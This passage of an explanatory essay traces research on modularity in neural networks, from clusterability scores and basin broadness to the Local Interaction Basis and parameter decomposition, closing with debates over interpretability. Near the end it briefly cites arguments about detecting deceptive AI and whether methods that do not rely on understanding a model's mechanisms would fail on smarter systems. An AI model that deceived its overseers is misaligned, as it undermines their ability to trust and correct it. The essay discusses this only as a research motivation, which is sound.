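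One fix is to hold A constant while varying B, then average over the values of A. This gives 1 bit for the XOR case and leaves the two earlier answers unchanged. But 1 bit isn't obviously right. When the network runs normally, B always cancels A, and one complaint against weight-based scores was that they count connections that cancel. The team would have had to decide whether a measure should count influence that appears only under intervention.

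They acknowledged that they had no proof, only intuition and a coin-toss example. They were most uncertain about which values to give B and how often. They also didn't know how to handle groups of neurons that span several layers and pass information both ways, and they hadn't settled how many modules to look for.

To turn a measure of exchange between two parts into a measure of modularity, the team suggested calculating the exchange for every way of splitting a network in two, taking the split with the least exchange as the modules, and dividing the average exchange by this minimum. A split that cuts off only a few neurons will show little exchange, so the calculation needs some weighting, which the team did not specify. Sixty-four neurons have about nine quintillion such splits, so the team hoped to sample some of them and to search for the best with a genetic algorithm, using a measure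 that takes less compute for most of the steps.

Experiment 9 on their list was meant to test which of the measures that need less compute could be trusted. The experimenter would train a very small network, for example on the retina task, and compare how the different measures divide it. The experimenter would also try to build networks that score well on one measure without being modular in any intuitive sense. The team already had reason for concern, because a measure based on weights seemed to disagree badly with one based on derivatives, which track how much one neuron's output changes with another's. One could show statistically significant modularity in a network where the other showed none.

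### Looking for modules in trained networks

The same disagreement affects the best-known search for modules in trained networks. Filan and his colleagues used the normalised cut. For each cluster of neurons, it divides the total weight of the connections leaving the cluster by the total weight of all connections at its neurons, counting connections inside the cluster twice, once for each end. It then adds up these fractions, so a lower number means more cleanly separated clusters. For the two triangles it is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7. Dividing by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside, here 1/7.

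*Clusterability in Neural Networks* studies networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing, with 90% of their weights removed. It compares each network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer, to test whether the arrangement of the weights matters beyond their sizes. With ten clusters, all ten of the digit networks trained in the ordinary way had a lower cut than every one of 320 shuffled copies.

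The difference was reliable but small. On average, about 71% of a cluster's connection weight led outside it, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It also reports that, of ten networks trained on small colour photographs, five were each less clusterable than all of their own shuffled copies.

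Filan and his colleagues also tested whether clusters reflect the structure of the task. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. For some networks, the two digits were always the same, and the answer was that digit. For others, the digits were random, and the answer was the last digit of their sum, which should encourage a network to read each half separately. The second group was more clusterable relative to shuffled copies but not in absolute terms. Each of six large image classifiers trained by other researchers was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies.

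The 2022 team reported in June of that year that, according to Filan, he and his colleagues had rerun these experiments with a different measure and found no more modularity than chance would produce. Casper, Hod and colleagues nevertheless concluded in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that image classifiers are often highly clusterable, with clusters that specialise. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) had already grouped neurons by correlated outputs as well as by wiring. The 2022 team welcomed that but thought the approach still relied on the older measure. Because the verdict depends so much on the method, it is fair to conclude that ordinary training produces some non-random arrangement of weights, but that nobody had shown this to amount to modules.

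Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped neurons by what they do rather than by their weights. They tried eight definitions of similarity. Four compare what drives the neurons, such as whether they respond to the same images, and four compare what the neurons affect, such as whether changing them alters the network's answer in the same way. Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 small networks on handwritten digits and, for each definition, found the grouping with the highest Q.

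Definitions based on inputs mostly grouped neurons the same way as one another, as did definitions based on effects, but the two families agreed little with each other. Training improved that agreement only slightly. Two neurons that respond to the same stroke of a digit may push the network towards different answers, in which case a definition based on inputs would group them but one based on effects would not. A developer who wants to delete a harmful ability needs groups based on effects, while someone asking what a network has detected in an image needs groups based on inputs. The networks and the task were small, and Lange and colleagues thought the two families might agree more in larger models with more structured tasks.

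Lange and colleagues found that dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, raised Q more than any other method they tried. They had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, it made neurons into near-copies of one another, so that if one is off, another can supply the same signal. These copies form clusters, but this redundancy has little to do with a division of labour. Filan and colleagues had also found that dropout made networks more clusterable, and Lange and colleagues suggested that redundancy may be the reason.

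Specialisation is easier to see when designers split some of a network's layers into separate branches. According to *Branch Specialization*, neurons with related functions then tend to collect in the same branch, and there is evidence of similar groupings in image networks without branches.

### Language models

In 2022, a project that Wentworth mentored examined Meta's OPT language models, guided by the hypothesis that larger networks are more modular. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, the project's write-up, comes from the same early, exploratory period as the team's own posts. The researcher wanted something like a brain scan, in which different kinds of text would activate different regions, but admitted in the comments that the method had not followed this idea as well as hoped. The researcher also struggled to see how modules could form around the residual stream.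 Every layer in a transformer reads and adds to this running list of numbers, so any layer can in principle send a signal to any later one.

*LLM Modularity*, a March 2023 forum study that credits Bushnaq's work as its inspiration, tested for modules by deleting neurons. The aim was to remove a language model's ability to write code while keeping its other abilities, and then to do the reverse. By the study's own measure, the abilities were up to about 65–75% separable. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) extended this work to a vision transformer and to Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters.

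The evidence for specialised neurons had become stronger by 2025. Researchers examined 18 popular language models with the procedure that neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language system. Deleting the units it picked out severely damaged performance on language tasks, but deleting random units did not. The same procedure found units specialised for reasoning and for social understanding in some of the models, though the models differed a great deal.

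Deletion is a better test of function than any score based on weights, because it shows what the rest of the network can do without a part. In 2026, Roland and colleagues judged their removable modules this way. But deletion doesn't show that the deleted units interact mainly with one another, which is what would make them a module. Neurons scattered across every layer could all be essential for language and still interact mostly with neurons that do other things. Knowing which neurons these were would do little to help someone understand them separately from the rest of the network.

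It would also help to know how modular a network is before training starts, which is the subject of experiment 7. The team described two extremes for a network with random weights. In one, noise wipes out most signals before they travel far, so distant parts are nearly independent and training has to build channels between them. In the other, almost everything affects everything else, and training has to build the boundaries. Filan and his colleagues' untrained networks look more like the second case. When they divided such a network into 12 clusters, about 86% of the average cluster's connection weight led outside it, not far below the 92% expected from 12 equal clusters chosen at random. That figure describes only the wiring, though, while experiment 7 is about how far information travels.

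### Whether neurons are the right parts

All these measures assign whole neurons to modules. By July 2022 the team had begun to doubt that this made sense, partly because of comments from Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so it may serve several modules. Whichever module it is assigned to, the measure will then show information passing between modules that may not exchange any.

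A network in experiment 1 would have this problem if it stored the two digits, x and y, as x + y in one neuron and x − y in another. No grouping of neurons would separate the digits, but half the sum of the two neurons' values is x and half their difference is y. The team was therefore considering modules made of such combinations instead of neurons, though they had only begun to work out how.

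## From modules to the geometry of the loss, and how the bet was later judged

While the team was still looking for a measure of modularity, it began to study the loss. A trained network is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per parameter, and the loss is the height of a landscape over that space. Training ends near the bottom of a valley, or basin. Basin broadness is how far the parameters can move from there before the loss rises noticeably.

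Gradient descent probably finds broad basins more easily, and some researchers suspected that networks in broad basins also do better on new data. If modular solutions were in broader basins, training would tend to find them even if nobody rewarded modularity, and the team would have the beginnings of a selection theorem.

Several of the team's theories predicted that modular solutions would be broader on average. In June 2022 they wrote that their own experiments with small networks on the retina task seemed to agree, but they gave no numbers. Experiment 2 on their list was a larger test. The experimenter would train image networks of varying modularity to zero training loss, then change the parameters slightly and compare how quickly the loss rises. The comparison needs a trustworthy modularity score, which the team did not have.

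Experiment 10 was to build tools for visualising broad basins, in the hope that the pictures would lead to new ideas. The team especially wanted to see where different training inputs constrain the parameters in overlapping ways, an idea they took from *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022). If a network has n parameters and one output, each of k training inputs normally removes one direction in which the parameters can move freely, leaving n − k free directions. More directions stay free if the constraints overlap, which often happens when a network discards information that distinguishes one input from another.

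### A formula for broadness

In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (2022), McDougall, Griffin and Bushnaq calculated what makes a basin broad. Let f(x, θ) be the network's output, a single number, for input x and parameters θ. The loss adds up an error ℓ over the training inputs, L(θ) = Σₓ ℓ(f(x, θ), y(x)), where y(x) is the correct answer. At the bottom of the basin the slope is zero, so a small change δ in the parameters raises the loss by about

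½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are the basin's principal directions, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along them. A large eigenvalue means that the loss rises steeply in that direction, and an eigenvalue of zero means that the basin is flat there, at least in this approximation.

The chain rule gives each entry of the Hessian as

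Hⱼₖ = Σₓ [ℓ″ · ∂f/∂θⱼ · ∂f/∂θₖ + ℓ′ · ∂²f/∂θⱼ∂θₖ],

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the error with respect to the output. At perfect loss the network is right on every training input, so ℓ′ is zero for each of them and the second term disappears. With squared error, scaled so that ℓ″ = 1, this leaves

Hⱼₖ = Σₓ ∂f/∂θⱼ · ∂f/∂θₖ.

Each entry is the inner product of two of the output's derivatives, which is their product summed over the data. If the inner product is zero, the two derivatives are orthogonal functions.

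The network f = θ₁·x + θ₂·2x, trained on the inputs −1 and 1, has two features, x and 2x, which are its derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The entries of the Hessian are Σx² = 2, Σ2x² = 4 (twice) and Σ4x² = 8, and its eigenvalues are 0 and 10. Raising θ₁ by 2 and lowering θ₂ by 1 changes the output by 2x − 2x = 0, so the basin is flat in that direction. The network has two parameters but only one independent feature. If the features are 1 and x instead, the entries are 2, 0 (twice) and 2, both eigenvalues are 2, and no direction is flat. A basin is therefore broader when the network has fewer independent features, or smaller ones.

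This formula does not mention modules. The team had come to doubt that neurons were the right parts to group, so they proposed using orthogonal features instead. For each layer, a researcher would multiply the activations of each pair of neurons, sum the products over the training data, and use the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as the new units. Signals from different units could then no longer cancel, and the team hoped each unit would have one understandable meaning.

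However, orthogonal units need not be meaningful, as the two-digit task from experiment 1 shows. Suppose a layer stores two independent random digits from 0 to 9, x and y, in separate neurons. The averages of x² and y² are both 28.5, and the average of xy is 20.25. The eigenvectors of the matrix of these averages are the sum and difference of the two neurons, so the method would mix digits that the network keeps apart. Subtracting each neuron's average first doesn't solve the problem, because every rotation of the two neurons then gives orthogonal units of equal size, and the method can't tell which rotation separates the digits.

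### Objections to the formula

Spencer Becker-Kahn, a researcher in the same training programme as Hebbar, objected that most networks have many outputs. The Hessian is then Σₓ JᵀMJ, where J contains the gradients of all the outputs and M contains the second derivatives of the error with respect to those outputs. It reduces to plain inner products only if M is a multiple of the identity matrix, as it is for squared error. Bushnaq asked whether any loss used in practice has off-diagonal terms that would prevent this reduction. The standard loss for language models has them, since the entry of M for two different words with predicted probabilities p and q is −pq. These models also cannot reach perfect loss, because nobody can predict text with certainty.

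Becker-Kahn also questioned the word "feature". The post's example, f = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos(x), is linear in its parameters, so the derivatives with respect to those parameters are the functions 1, x and cos(x) that the network combines. But in a deeper network such as f = θ₂g(θ₁x), the derivative with respect to θ₁ is θ₂g′(θ₁x)x, which is not the output of any neuron. Bushnaq replied that for very small changes even a deep network behaves like one large linear layer, with these derivatives as its features. He called the mathematics "just a suggestive hint", not a derivation. The team had been looking for a basic unit for a definition of modularity, and he thought the formula suggested a promising class of candidates.

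A week after the post, Becker-Kahn published a broader criticism. The calculation holds for almost any smooth function and does not depend on layers, starting weights or gradient descent, so he doubted that it could show much about neural networks. Hebbar's results support this doubt. In networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the number of flat directions poorly predicted which solution training would find. Hebbar later wrote that his post had not held up well.

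### Why modular networks might have broader basins

Bushnaq continued this work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) moved from the Hessian to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies how the volume of parameter space with loss below a threshold ε shrinks as ε falls. If the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, the network's effective parameter count is 2λ. With the features 1 and x, the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so the count is 2. With x and 2x, it is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so the count is 1.

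They also measured how far a network's outputs move from their values at the end of training, instead of how far they are from the correct answers. The trained network has zero loss by this definition, so the theory no longer depends on perfect training.

Measuring volume also avoids an error that can come from relying on the Hessian. If the loss is w₁²w₂², either parameter can move alone from the origin without raising the loss, but moving both raises it. The zero-loss region is therefore a cross, and the effective parameter count is 1. The second derivatives at the origin are all zero, which would wrongly suggest that both parameters are free and the count is 0.

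Bushnaq and colleagues used this kind of interference to argue that modular networks should have broader basins. If two modules do not interact, free changes to the parameters of one cannot restrict free changes to the other, so the free directions in both add up. If one module passes variables to the other, only changes that preserve those variables are sure not to interfere, so each additional variable adds a constraint. All else being equal, a modular network should therefore have fewer effective parameters, and training should favour it.

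Of the work that followed the 2022 project, this argument comes closest to the selection theorem the team wanted, but it holds the connections between modules fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that changing those connections might add further free directions, and that they had not worked out the effect. They also say that non-modular solutions might be far more numerous, or that a task might have no modular solution with low loss. They knew of no comparable advantage for non-modular networks, but their not knowing of one is only weak evidence about what training selects.

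Researchers could also use this argument to find modules, by looking for the division of the network that gives the smallest total importance to connections between modules. A connection weaker than √ε has too small an effect to matter at the chosen threshold, and above √ε a connection's importance grows with the logarithm of its strength. With ε = 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.01 has no importance, and one of strength 0.1 has half the importance of one of strength 1. Two separate connections of strength 0.1 restrict the modules as much as a single connection of strength 1, whereas adding up the weights would give the pair only a fifth of the single connection's importance.

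### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), including Griffin, tested the programme on trained networks. Their method replaces the neurons in each layer with new directions. It first drops directions in which the activations hardly vary. It then rotates the rest according to how they affect the next layer and drops those with no effect. The researchers measured how strongly the remaining features in adjacent layers interact, and divided the resulting graph into modules by maximising a Q-score calculated from the logarithms of those strengths. This Q-score is based on signals instead of the usual weights.

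The researchers compared their method with principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which activations vary most. One test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so a good method should put each frequency in its own module. The modules mostly separated the frequencies in the best example, which the researchers selected and tuned, but the method did not do this reliably. In the attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, the new features needed fewer interactions than principal components in all five networks, but in the next layer this was true in only three.

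Results were better on five small networks that classified colour photographs. The new features interacted more sparsely in every layer of all five. In the network the researchers examined most closely, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. They also found one direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. Setting it to the average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had identified its function.

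The method failed at its main purpose on two language models, GPT-2 small and the much smaller TinyStories-1M. Interactions were somewhat sparser in some layers, more consistently in the smaller model. But the features were no easier to interpret than principal components, and the researchers found no evidence of modularity in the graphs. In GPT-2 small, they could interpret four features that tracked a word's position in the text, but made little sense of the rest.

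This does not show that language models lack modules. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that this assumption was the problem. A network can store more features than it has neurons if only a few are active at once, an arrangement called superposition. No rotation of the neurons can then give every feature its own direction.

### Splitting up the weights

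In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues stopped looking for better directions in the activations and divided up the weights instead. They describe research on flat directions in the loss as a direct inspiration. The 2022 formula identifies directions that are flat across all the training data, whereas parameter decomposition uses the fact that many more directions are flat for any single input.

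For example, suppose the network with features 1 and x has trained parameters (3, 1), so that f = 3 + x. No direction is flat for the inputs −1 and 1 together, but (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1). On input 1, the component (2, 2) gives 2 + 2 = 4 and (1, −1) gives 0. On input −1, (2, 2) gives 0 and (1, −1) gives 1 + 1 = 2. Each component therefore produces the full output on one input and can be removed without changing the output on the other.

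Braun and colleagues trained components to add up to the network's weights, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible needed on any input. They tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In one, 50 neurons computed 100 functions, and the method found a component for each function, though some components also carried part of another function. The results were similar but less clean when the computation was spread over two layers. The method often needed extensive tuning, and because each component could be as large as the whole network, they considered it suitable only for toy models.

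A second method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, followed later in 2025. It used less memory because it built components from matrices that are each the product of one column and one row. It also tested whether a component was necessary by removing random combinations of components.

Random tests can miss the few combinations that do damage, so researchers at the company Goodfire and their collaborators searched for the most damaging ones (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). They used this stricter test to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces in its attention layers had a recognisable function even though they were spread over several attention heads, the units into which designers divide such layers. The researchers traced how the model chooses a gendered possessive pronoun and how it closes brackets.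 They also used what they had learned to rewrite by hand part of the model's algorithm for predicting emotions, and the edit had the intended effect. A successful edit is stronger evidence than a plausible label for a component, but this one was a proof of concept, and the model is smaller than GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

Parameter decomposition keeps the original hope of understanding a network one part at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues write that without modularity, nobody could decompose a network into separable functional units. But they use "modular" to mean that different parts do different things on different inputs, whereas the 2022 sense concerned how much the parts interact. Two components that are rarely needed together are modular in the new sense, even if they exchange a great deal of information whenever both are active.

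The newer work also leaves aside what makes networks modular. It looks for the parts of a finished network, so it needs no selection theorem. Those parts need not match human concepts, and Braun and colleagues count it as an advantage that their definition of a mechanism does not depend on whether people can interpret it. They do suggest using the same principles to design networks that are easier to decompose, which is closer to the 2022 plan.

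### Judgments of the bet

In June 2022 the team wrote that the theory and experiments were going very well, although only one person was coding experiments and ideas were accumulating faster than results. None of the posts listed under Bushnaq's name up to February 2025 has a title that announces a retrospective on modularity.

The authors' later work suggests they changed their minds about method. Bushnaq and Griffin moved from studying neurons to studying new directions in activation space, and Bushnaq then moved to weights. In 2024, McDougall published a tool for viewing the features found by sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. These changes don't show whether the authors rejected the original question, since researchers may leave a question because they think it was a mistake or because they need better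 tools to answer it.

Bushnaq stated his views most clearly in a debate, *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability* (2023). His opponent, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, especially if they want to counter deceptive AI. Bushnaq agreed that interpretability was then of practically no use, and thought most published work was very bad. He compared studying single neurons to asking which transistor in a laptop belongs to the web browser. He thought researchers should instead find a way to divide the computation into parts that, for example, do not causally interact. When Segerie asked whether this was modularity, Bushnaq said that was one name for it, but would not give details because he considered them hazardous to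 publish.

Bushnaq was confident because networks work on data they have never seen. He argued that a function with more parameters than training examples can do this only if it has a description much shorter than its list of weights. Segerie replied that some knowledge, such as the endgames that chess players memorise, has no short description. Bushnaq answered that a researcher could treat such knowledge as a database and study the rest of the algorithm separately.

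Bushnaq's argument gives good reason to expect structure, but less reason to expect that people can understand it. A description of a 175-billion-parameter model that used only a billion numbers would be very short for its subject, but still far too long to read. Segerie's example was a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2 for choosing between two names in a sentence. Their account of this one small choice was long and still incomplete. Bushnaq blamed the account's length and gaps on the division into attention heads, and the 2026 finding that useful pieces span several heads gives him some support.

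The same disagreement continued in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability was on the right track, but he wanted the field to speed up because AI was advancing faster. In December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic" work, which starts with a safety problem and judges methods by measurable progress on it. Leo Gao, who had led the work on sparse transformers at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding networks.

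Parameter decomposition belongs on the ambitious side. In 2023 Bushnaq argued that methods for detecting deception without understanding a model's mechanisms would probably fail on much smarter AI. If he is right, pragmatic methods may stop working when people need them most. For now, though, they work on larger models than parameter decomposition does. Roland and colleagues' removable modules, for example, worked in models about 75 times the size of the one Bushnaq and his colleagues decomposed.
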